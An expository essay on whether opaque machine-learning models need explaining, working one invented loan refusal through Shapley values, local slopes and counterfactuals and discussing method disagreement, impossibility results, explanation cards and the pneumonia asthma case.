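# Do opaque machine-learning models need to be explained? Fairness, recourse, safety and what makes an explanation good

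## Opaque models and what explanations are meant to secure

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to decide who gets credit, hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger, courts to predict who will reoffend, and employers to sort job applications. Often nobody can follow how the model gets from the facts about a person to the result. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much that matters and whether an explanation would solve the problem.

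### From inputs to a score

Suppose a university wants to know which students are likely to drop out. (The numbers here are invented.) For each past student it has a record of classes missed, exams failed, and whether the student left. A simple model multiplies each fact by a number called a weight and adds everything up, along with a fixed starting value:

z = −3 + 0.2 × (classes missed) + 0.8 × (exams failed)

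A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then converts z into a score between 0 and 1, which the university reads as a probability. A student who missed five classes and failed two exams gets z = −0.4 and a score of about 0.40. With only one failed exam, the score would have been about 0.23. If the university calls in everyone above 0.35, this student is called in but would not have been without the second failed exam.

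A training procedure, not a person, set the 0.2 and the 0.8. It started from arbitrary weights, computed scores for the past students, measured how far those scores were from the actual outcomes, adjusted each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeated these steps many times. The developers then tested the model on records they had held back, to see how often it was right. The procedure adjusts the weights only to match the records, so if the records contain a pattern that holds for a bad reason, the weights will probably reflect that too.

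A neural network does the same sort of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Its first layer computes many weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and passes the results (the network's activations) to the next layer, which repeats the process, until the last layer produces a score. The philosopher Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, mentions networks with up to a trillion weights. A developer can print out every weight, but this doesn't help, for two reasons given in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026): there are too many operations for anyone to survey, and a single operation has no meaning that a person could name. Unlike the 0.8 in the dropout model, which is the weight given to a failed exam, a weight deep inside a large network doesn't measure the effect of anything in particular.

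In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how a model works. A company may keep the model secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. The code may be public, but the person who needs to understand it may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Or the model may be too complex to follow. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a claimant's lack of training, but neither does much about a network that its own developers can't follow.

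A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. It is always opaque *to* somebody. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. It is "shallow" when a bank could find out why its system refused a customer but doesn't tell her, standard when the bank's analysts don't know either, and "deep" when no analyst could ever work out how the system reached its decision.

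### Readable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can read how it reaches each output. The dropout model qualifies. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* lists shallow decision trees and linear models with few inputs as the usual examples.

A simple form doesn't guarantee that a model is transparent, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. In his account, "transparent" might mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has a plain meaning, or that the training procedure provably settles on a single solution. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Even a weight with a plain meaning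 can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as inputs.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. It might be a list of the inputs that most affected the output, a highlighted patch of an X-ray, or a sentence in English. The explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not it persuades anyone.

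An explanation can easily be persuasive without being faithful to how a model reached its decision. Lipton describes a system in which one program learns to play a game while a second learns to comment on its moves, with human players' comments as the training examples. The second program improves by sounding more like a person, and nothing in its training ties its comments to the calculation behind the moves. People also give unfaithful explanations. Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grants that post-hoc explanations are frequently readable without being faithful, but still thinks that researchers who put readability first have taken broadly the right approach.

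Durán and Jongsma, whose argument Buijsman reports, suspect a regress in which a method that explains the model needs another method to verify it, and so on. Buijsman replies that some explanations are correct by construction. If the explanation is that the score would have crossed the threshold with one fewer failed exam, anyone can check this by rerunning the model. This seems right, and it stops the regress for statements of that kind, but a correct statement about one input doesn't explain how the model works.

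That gap matters because explaining a whole model is different from explaining one decision. In the dropout model, the same two weights explain both, since a failed exam adds 0.8 to every student's z. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) compares the difficulty to using a straight line to match a curve: the line can touch the curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. An explanation that is accurate for one applicant may be false for the next, so an inspector could read a hundred accurate explanations of single decisions without learning how the model will treat another applicant. Because of worries like these, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) favors models that people can read from the start.

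### What the explanation is for

Lipton's main complaint is that researchers praise "interpretability" without saying what they want it for. He finds at least five aims. People want to trust a model, to learn about causes in the world, to know whether a model will still work when conditions change, to get more information from it than a score, and to check that its decisions are fair. Some of these are weak reasons to want interpretability. If trust is only confidence that the model performs well, a good test record is enough to supply it. But someone might also care *which* cases the model gets right. Relying on a model adds no risk if its mistakes fall where people also make mistakes, whereas an equally accurate model that fails on cases people find easy needs watching.

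Lipton thinks these aims share a mismatch between what developers can measure in a test and what matters once the model is in use. An employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but training can only optimize a number. People ask for an interpretation when they care about something that number doesn't measure. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, still finds no formal definition of either "interpretability" or "explainability".

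Most of the public argument is about three goals, and different people need different things for each.

**Fairness** means, roughly, that the model doesn't treat people worse for irrelevant or forbidden reasons, such as race. Developers want to find the source of a disparity so they can remove it. Regulators, auditors and courts want to establish whether the disparity exists and breaks the law, which mostly requires facts about the whole model. A rejected applicant wants to know what happened in her own case.

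**Recourse** is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing their own circumstances, for example by paying off a debt. For recourse, the person affected needs the explanation most, and it must be about things she can change. In **contestation**, she instead challenges the decision as wrong, and somebody reviews and reverses it. Both she and the official who hears the appeal need grounds. When the European Union was adopting rules that some read as a right to an explanation, Lipton wrote that such an explanation would have to contain claims that someone could show to be false, together with some way of changing the decision if they are.

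**Safety** means that the model's errors don't cause harm, especially errors that the tests missed. Developers want to know whether the model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for an irrelevant reason and fails elsewhere. A doctor has the narrower question of whether to believe the model's score for a particular patient. The patient may have little use for the arithmetic but a strong need for assurance that someone competent has checked it.

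A single explanation is unlikely to serve all of these readers, so *Towards algorithm auditing* calls for explanations suited to the recipient's expertise, whether that recipient is a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

People who say that a model "needs" an explanation may be making any of three claims, and evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on the others.

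An explanation is *necessary* for a goal if nobody can reach the goal without one. A single counterexample can refute a claim of necessity. If auditors established that a model was unfair by comparing outcomes across groups, without knowing how the model worked, then explanation wasn't necessary for finding that out. An explanation is *sufficient* if having it guarantees the goal. A model that everyone could read but that still treated people unfairly would show that explanation isn't sufficient for fairness. An explanation is *useful* if it makes success more likely or easier. One example can't settle whether it does. That requires comparing people who had the explanation with people who didn't, and the comparison might show that the explanation made no difference or made matters worse.

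Babic and colleagues hold that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ethical use of a model. They imagine a model that predicts when patients will die. Telling a patient how the model arrived at the date does not settle whether anyone should have told her the date. They also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair procedure for allocating donor organs that lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Nobody should trust that rule, even though everyone can read it. The example shows that explanation is not sufficient, but it also shows that explanation is useful, because reading the rule is how somebody would discover the penalty for the sports car.

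### Krishnan's argument

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) disputes the claim that interpretability is necessary and criticizes the habit of treating opacity as a problem in itself. She first argues that when someone asks for an "understandable" model, it isn't clear whether they want to understand the output, the inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the output. An account of the inner workings may not supply those reasons. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, quotes the comparison that this would be like asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Müller agrees that a customer who asks why the bank refused her wants a justification, and that a causal history is no substitute for one.

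She then asks what interpretability is supposed to achieve and looks for other ways to achieve it. Buijsman goes through her answers one by one.

- People want to be *justified in believing* the output. On a well-respected theory of knowledge, reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. A strong enough test record would then do. (The ethicist Alex John London reaches a similar conclusion from medicine, where doctors rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain.)
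- People want to *prevent discrimination*. Auditors can compare outcomes across groups, examine the training data and try the model on artificial cases. Krishnan allows that interpretability may help here, as "one tool among many".
- People want to *reconcile* a model's output with a human judgement. For this, she thinks, it is enough to know which features each relied on. If doctor and model used different evidence and agree, their agreement counts for more than if both used the same evidence. Tests can reveal which features a model tracks without anyone following its steps.

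So the call for interpretability, in Krishnan's words, ends up "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". On her view, someone who worries about discrimination should say so and use whatever detects it best. She doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability, and she leaves room for it in scientific discovery and perhaps in winning public acceptance.

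The obvious reply is that some goals may be reachable only through understanding. Buijsman mostly concedes the point to Krishnan on fairness, but adds that nobody can guarantee that outcome tests will catch everything. He disagrees more about single decisions. Software can flag a patient as unlike anyone in the training data, but the flag doesn't show whether the model handled that patient sensibly. If a doctor and the model reach different conclusions from the same evidence, a list of that evidence won't show which of them to believe.

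Buijsman's 2026 article questions what a model's test record shows. A model usually advises a person, who then decides, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the model's. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with or without help from a model that was right 86% of the time. Those without help scored 55.5% and those with it scored 53.9%, because when they disagreed with the model they mostly kept their own answer.

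Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanations, such as lists of important inputs, have so far brought little or no improvement in experiments. He replies that they also left people no better at predicting what the model would do, so the experiments never tested the effect of real understanding. That is a fair reading, since the experimenters measured understanding separately, but it leaves the benefit largely unproven. The best support comes from a few studies in which explanations built for the particular task made the output easier to check, and people followed bad advice less often.

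The reply is strongest on contestation. Two people can agree on all the facts in a file and disagree about what follows from them. Someone who wants to challenge the reasoning behind a decision has to know what the reasoning was, and Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation there. Krishnan's own method of naming the goal directly seems to lead to the same conclusion, because the goal of challenging the reasoning already includes knowing the reasons. Even so, the person needs an explanation of the *decision*. Buijsman accepts that an official could give one while using an opaque model for support, provided that the official's reasons justify the decision without the model.

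It is hard to say in general how far any of this applies to a particular hospital or welfare office, and Buijsman's earlier chapter ends its survey with a call for specific cases, with the stakes laid out. The same three questions apply to each of the ten cases that follow: whether an explanation was necessary to reach the goal, whether it was sufficient, and whether it was useful at all.

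## One refused loan explained in several ways: what makes an explanation good

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with the following rule. (The bank, the rule and the applicant are invented.)

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 4

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. Debt lowers the score only for people without a steady job; for everyone else the middle term is zero. The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no steady job. She scores 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, the bank refuses her, and she asks why.

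This rule makes a good test because it is short enough to explain without a special method. With a real opaque model, there is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with, which the philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call the ground-truth problem. Here anyone can check each explanation by hand, so if two of them differ, both are still right about the model.

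### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known way to compute these numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied his method to machine-learning models as SHAP, now one of the most popular explanation methods.

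The calculation compares the applicant with a reference person who has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and a steady job, and who scores +1. The applicant scores 3 points lower. To divide up those 3 points, we start from the reference person, swap in the applicant's values one at a time, and record how far the score falls at each step. Changing income lowers the score by 1 whenever it happens, but the effects of debt and job depend on which changes first. If the steady job goes first, the existing debt of 5 starts to count and the score falls by 1, and raising the debt to 10 then takes off another 1. If the debt rises first, the score stays the same, and losing the job then lowers it by 2. The Shapley value of each feature is its average effect over all six possible orders, which is −1.5 for the job, −1 for income and −0.5 for debt, adding up to −3.

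For a model with d features, the formula for feature j is:

φ(j) = Σ over J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

J runs through every set of features that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of features in the set. v(J) is the score of a hybrid with the applicant's values for the features in J and the reference person's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in J change before j does. SHAP usually averages v over many reference people from the data instead of using just one.

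If the reference person's debt is lowered from 5 to 0, the reference score is still +1, since the bank ignores the debts of people with steady jobs. But the Shapley values are now −1 for each of the three features. The job is no longer the main reason for the refusal, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

### Local slopes

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) works without a reference person. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on all of them, and fits a small linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to her. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. When the alterations are small, these coefficients approximate the gradient, which is the list of the original model's slopes at her position. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore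 treats LIME as a variant of the gradient.

The loan model's slopes show that another thousand euros of income adds 0.1 to the output and another thousand of debt subtracts 0.2, so debt counts twice as much. The job is a yes-or-no input, so it has no slope. These slopes hold only for applicants similar to this one. For somebody with a steady job, the slope for debt is zero.

Some tools also multiply each slope by the applicant's value, a method called gradient × input. Income then gets 0.1 × 40 = +4 and debt gets −2, so income now ranks above debt, reversing the earlier order. Her income also now counts in her favour, whereas it counted against her in both sets of Shapley values. Again, neither sign is wrong, because an income of 40,000 euros is better than nothing and worse than 50,000.

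### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They wanted explanations that an ordinary person could use without learning anything about the model's internals.

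The refusal has three simple explanations of this kind. The applicant would have scored exactly 0 and got the loan if her income had been 60, if she had no debt, or if she had a steady job, with everything else unchanged in each case.

For a complicated model, a computer has to search for the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues turn the training procedure around: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the data, to find an altered applicant x′ that solves

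min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the real applicant, y′ is the score she wants (0, in this case) and d is a measure of distance. The squared term penalizes missing the target score, and the distance term penalizes moving away from the real applicant. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program keeps raising it until the model's score for x′ is close enough to the target.

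A lot then depends on what "distance" means. With ordinary squared distance, and the job left alone, the closest solution for the loan applicant is an income of 44 and a debt of 2. That is correct (4.4 − 0.4 − 4 = 0), but squared distance tends to spread small changes over every feature, and with two hundred features the result would be unreadable. So they suggest adding up the plain differences, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

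d(x, x′) = Σ over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people in the data from the middle value. This version tends to change only a few features, but it makes the advice depend on the bank's other customers. If incomes typically vary by 10 and debts by 4, raising income to 60 is a distance of 2 and paying off the debt is 2.5, so the program recommends the higher income. If debts typically vary by 8, paying off the debt is a distance of only 1.25, so the program recommends that instead. The MAD of a yes-or-no input, such as having a steady job, is usually zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so somebody has to choose a number by hand.

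Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. The search returned race values of 0.3 or −1, when the only possible values were 0 for white and 1 for Black. They then ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closest result. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged, which is decent evidence that the network predicted lower grades for students because they were Black. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the result. The researchers think large-scale statistics are likely to work better than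 explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

The results for the loan, side by side:

| Method | Income | Debt | Steady job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference debt 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley values, reference debt 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Slope per thousand euros | +0.1 | −0.2 | none |
| Gradient × input | +4 | −2 | none |
| Counterfactuals | raise to 60 | pay off all 10 | find one |

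Someone who reads only the top row would look for a job, but one who reads only the slopes would start paying off debt. Every entry is true of the same short formula, so we need a criterion besides truth to decide which explanation the bank should give.

### What philosophers have required

Philosophers of science debated what counts as an explanation long before people wanted explanations of computer decisions. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Schuster and Boge give the standard example of deriving the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and trigonometry. The bank can explain the score of −2 in the same way, by deriving it from the scoring rule, which serves as the law, and the circumstances given on the application form.

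The standard objections carry over as well. The same trigonometry yields the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole. Likewise, anyone who knows the applicant's score, income and job can derive that her debt is 10, and nobody would think the score explains the debt. A derivation also stays valid if somebody adds irrelevant facts to it, such as the weather. And for a large neural network the full derivation is the entire calculation, which no one can follow. (Some philosophers do hold that a network's configuration can serve as the law. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network is anything like a law.)

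James Woodward's account deals with the flagpole problem. In his view, to explain something is to show what would have happened if things had been different, and the test is what an intervention would change. Changing the debt would change the score, but overriding the score would leave the debt as it was, so the debt helps explain the score and not the other way round. The weather is no part of the explanation because changing it would not affect the score. All three counterfactuals pass this test, at least as changes to the application form. In a person's life, it is harder to change one thing alone. Someone who finds a steady job will probably earn a different income too, which is why Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together.

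But Woodward's test doesn't help us choose among the three. Bas van Fraassen's account is more useful for that. He called explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context", and the context mainly supplies a contrast. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose the applicant has a colleague with the same income and the same debt who got the loan. The whole answer to "why me and not him?" is that he has a steady job. If instead she has a friend with the same income and no steady job who got the loan, the answer is that the friend has no debt.

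This helps explain the Shapley results. The reference person supplies the contrast, so replacing the one with a debt of 5 by the one with no debt changed the question. The applicant isn't told which question the numbers answer. A programmer chose the reference group, perhaps by accepting the software's default, and the applicant receives three numbers that look like facts about her alone.

### How people choose and judge explanations

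Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He found strong support for the idea that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing (the "fact") happened instead of another (the "foil").

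People also select only a few causes to explain an event. Hilton mapped the causes of a fatal car accident described in a few paragraphs and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people name one or two. They tend to choose abnormal causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen was certainly present and the seals were only likely to have been faulty. They also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. In one experiment, a man comes home late to find his wife dying, and participants who imagined undoing a cause of the delay overwhelmingly chose his decision to stop at a bar, not the traffic. By these standards, the explanation given to the loan applicant should mention her lack of a job if most applicants have one, and her debt if she took it on deliberately.

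When people judge someone else's explanation, they favour simplicity, generality and fit with what they already believe. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and participants preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to three separate ones. Lombrozo suspected that participants were guessing at probabilities, so she ran a similar experiment and gave them the frequencies. They still leaned towards the simple explanation, though less strongly, and chose the complicated one only when it was considerably more likely.

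An explanation that gives only statistics satisfies hardly anybody. Miller's example is a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. A bank that writes "we refuse most people with your profile" is giving the same kind of explanation.

All this is evidence about which explanations people *like*. Miller separates that from whether an explanation is true, which he treats as necessary but not sufficient. He also suggests that simpler explanations may build trust better than more likely ones. A bank or a hospital could use that as advice, but it is equally a warning that people may trust an explanation that is less likely to be true.

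### Five criteria, and where they conflict

The accounts above suggest that an explanation should have five properties. It should be *faithful*, because a derivation from the wrong rule explains nothing. It should be *contrastive*, making clear what the applicant is being compared with. It should be *brief*, because people can use only one or two causes at a time. It should be *stable*, so that it still holds if the applicant's circumstances change slightly, and a nearly identical applicant would get nearly the same explanation. Woodward and Lombrozo both treat this kind of robustness as a merit in a cause. Finally, it should be *usable* for whatever the person wants to do. In an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues, people preferred the kind of explanation that matched their task.

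For the toy model, the bank can nearly manage all five in two sentences. An applicant with a steady job needs an income of at least 40,000 euros. An applicant without one needs at least 40,000 euros plus twice her debt. No real opaque model can be described that briefly without losing detail, so a shorter explanation is a less faithful one. The only completely faithful account of a large network is the network itself. Schuster and Boge report a proposal by Søgaard to minimize a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its departure from the model. Somebody still has to set the weights, and the choice depends on the audience, since a developer looking for a bug will want more detail than a customer deciding whether to believe the result.

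In an experiment that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to people, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Correct and complete explanations helped people understand the system best but took the most effort. Explanations that were correct but incomplete, as a single counterfactual is, were the least popular and prompted the most requests for clarification.

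Brevity also conflicts with stability. Each of the three counterfactuals puts the applicant at exactly 0, with no margin. If she pays off her whole debt but loses 500 euros of income in the meantime, she scores −0.05 and the bank refuses her again. The advice was true and short, but it didn't warn her that losing income could change the result.

The best answer to her question may be of little use to her because it names something she can't change. If she asks why her colleague got a loan and she didn't, the answer is that she has no steady job. But if she can't take one because she is looking after a sick parent, it is more useful to tell her about her debt. What a refused person can do with an explanation depends on a good deal besides the model. An auditor at the bank would be more interested to learn that the model counts debt only against people without steady jobs, which no entry in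 the table shows.

### When the methods disagree in practice

Such conflicts also occur in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They were bothered when the methods gave different top features, a different order or a different sign. They didn't mind different numbers, since nearly all thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

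Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement. They applied the measures to six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and gradient × input, on two sets of records about people, a collection of news articles and a collection of images. On records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

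They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the comparisons that included it, and gradient × input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Almost another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. Miller's review would predict this reliance on intuition, but it is a poor way to find faults, since a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look wrong. Of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The headline figure that 86% resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all therefore represents only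 12 of 14 people, and is less reliable than the measurements of disagreement.

It is less clear what the disagreement means. Krishna and colleagues suspect that as models get more complex, the methods produce "differently false explanations". That may well happen, but the loan example shows that methods can also disagree when all of them are right, because they answer different questions. In that case there is no single correct method to look for, and the practitioner should first decide what she wants to know.

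One response is to remove the disagreement, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the developer can control how much explanation methods disagree about them. Schuster and Boge also want methods to agree, but they recognise that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they first require each method to give consistent results across related cases. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies", and agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are independent. In Krishna's data the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so their agreement confirms little. Agreement that a developer has trained into a model seems weak evidence for the same reason.

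### What attributions cannot reveal

Several mathematical results suggest that, for some purposes, better methods can't fix these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered methods that, like SHAP, are complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score) and linear (if one model is the sum of two others, so are its attributions). They showed that if the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant, it contains a model with exactly that attribution and behaviour.

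The loan example illustrates this. The Shapley calculation above used only two incomes, 40 and 50. Suppose a second bank has the same rule, except that a quirk of training makes it subtract 2 points for incomes strictly between 40 and 50. The Shapley values are identical at both banks, but a raise to 45 lifts the applicant's score from −2 to −1.5 at the first and lowers it to −3.5 at the second. She can't tell from "income: −1" which bank she is dealing with, and a test based on the attribution alone would do no better than guessing.

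Any summary loses something, and Bilodeau and colleagues grant that there are always two different models with the same attribution. Their result is serious because the lost information can be exactly what the applicant wanted to know, whether earning more would help.

Their theorem requires complicated models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related proof that attributions to individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes giving the group a single number. That would suit the loan model, where debt and job make no difference alone, compared with the debt-free reference person, but together lower the score by 2 points. Shapley values divide this effect evenly, giving −1 to each. A group score of −2 would describe what the model does more accurately.

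Günther and colleagues, who published the first version of their result in 2025, ask more generally whether a local explanation gives the applicant any information about the model that she didn't already have from her score. If she knows only what type of model the bank uses, her score rules out every model of that type that would have scored her differently. The explanation then rules out the remaining models that would have come with a different explanation. It is *informative* if, for some other applicants drawn at random, there is a probability above zero that this second step reduces the number of combinations of scores they could get.

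Explanations are often uninformative. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative once the depth has a known limit. Slopes are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative if there are limits on how steep the slopes are and how quickly they change. The proofs rely on the fact that a flexible enough model can be adjusted within a tiny region to produce the required explanation, whatever its behavior elsewhere. Without such limits, any finite number of explanations leaves the applicant no better informed. This proves the earlier worry about an inspector reading a hundred accurate explanations.

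Counterfactuals do somewhat better. If the bank can guarantee that no smaller change would have been enough, the applicant learns the model's result for a whole region around her present situation, which is informative for any of the model types they studied. But practical search programs find a nearby point with the other result without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Such a point is easy to check by rerunning the model, as Buijsman says, but it gives no information about any other point.

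The definition is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out for certain. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future work. They also limit the result to data in tables and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data. Most banks' models are probably not as jagged as the worst case in the proofs. But the applicant can't know that about her own bank's model, and if she assumes that it is smooth, the conclusions she credits to the explanation come from that assumption.

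### Explanation cards

The natural remedy is to give her the missing information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation stating which conclusions the explanation supports. The researchers think people tend to assume three things about a counterfactual: that doing more than the advice requires won't hurt, that the advice will still work if their other circumstances change slightly, and that similar people would get the same advice. The provider can check each assumption against the model and report how far it holds.

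Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records. The system refuses an applicant for lack of savings and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount will also do, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might undo the result. A shorter card for the invented applicant could state that a steady job would be enough whatever her debt, as long as her income doesn't fall below 40,000 euros.

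SHAP is harder. In one of their examples, from a model that predicts heart disease, a plot of SHAP values for a patient and 50 similar people seems to show risk rising with age. When the researchers changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose, because the attributions of other features had also shifted. The card for SHAP therefore shows the range of actual changes in the model's prediction, and if that range is very wide, the doctor knows to ignore the plot.

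This seems a sensible fix, and it puts the burden on the party that can run the model. It makes the explanations somewhat longer but more stable. Nobody yet knows whether applicants or doctors would read the cards correctly, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies for later.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels. *Application-grounded* evaluation gives an explanation to its intended users during their real task and measures whether they do the task better, which is slow and expensive. *Human-grounded* evaluation also tests people, but on a simpler task. Researchers might show volunteers an explanation of the loan decision and ask them to predict the next applicant's score, or to choose a change that would get her approved. *Functionally grounded* evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy for quality,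 such as the number of features in the explanation or how much it changes when the input changes slightly.

Krishna's agreement scores and the theorems about attributions belong to the functional level. They can show that an explanation lacks something a user would need, but not that it helps anyone. Kulesza's study of song listeners comes closer to showing a benefit, but a bad song recommendation matters less than a refused loan. To test the rival explanations at the application-grounded level, a bank would have to randomly assign refused applicants to receive a letter with Shapley values, a counterfactual, a card or only the refusal, then count how many in each group got the loan the next time they applied.

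## A pneumonia model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's probability of dying, and doctors would admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment saves money and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous places for people with weak immune systems. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the case in 2015. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which he wrote with Lou and colleagues, fitted a newer, readable kind of model to some of the same data.

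### The asthma rule

One method in the original study produced if-then rules. From one set of records, it learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The doctors found this odd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule didn't account for this treatment, so asthma itself appeared to lower the risk. A hospital that relied on such a model might have sent asthmatics home without that care.

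Nobody could read the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the networks had too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried that the networks had also learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the team chose logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum as the dropout model. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

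They gave up some accuracy for this. Accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused, the gap was only about 0.02.

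### Why held-out data could not show the fault

Testing the models on held-out records wouldn't have revealed the fault. The asthmatics in those records had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so a low risk score for them counted as a good prediction. Correcting the fault would probably have made the test result slightly worse, because the model would then have ranked some survivors as higher risk than patients who died.

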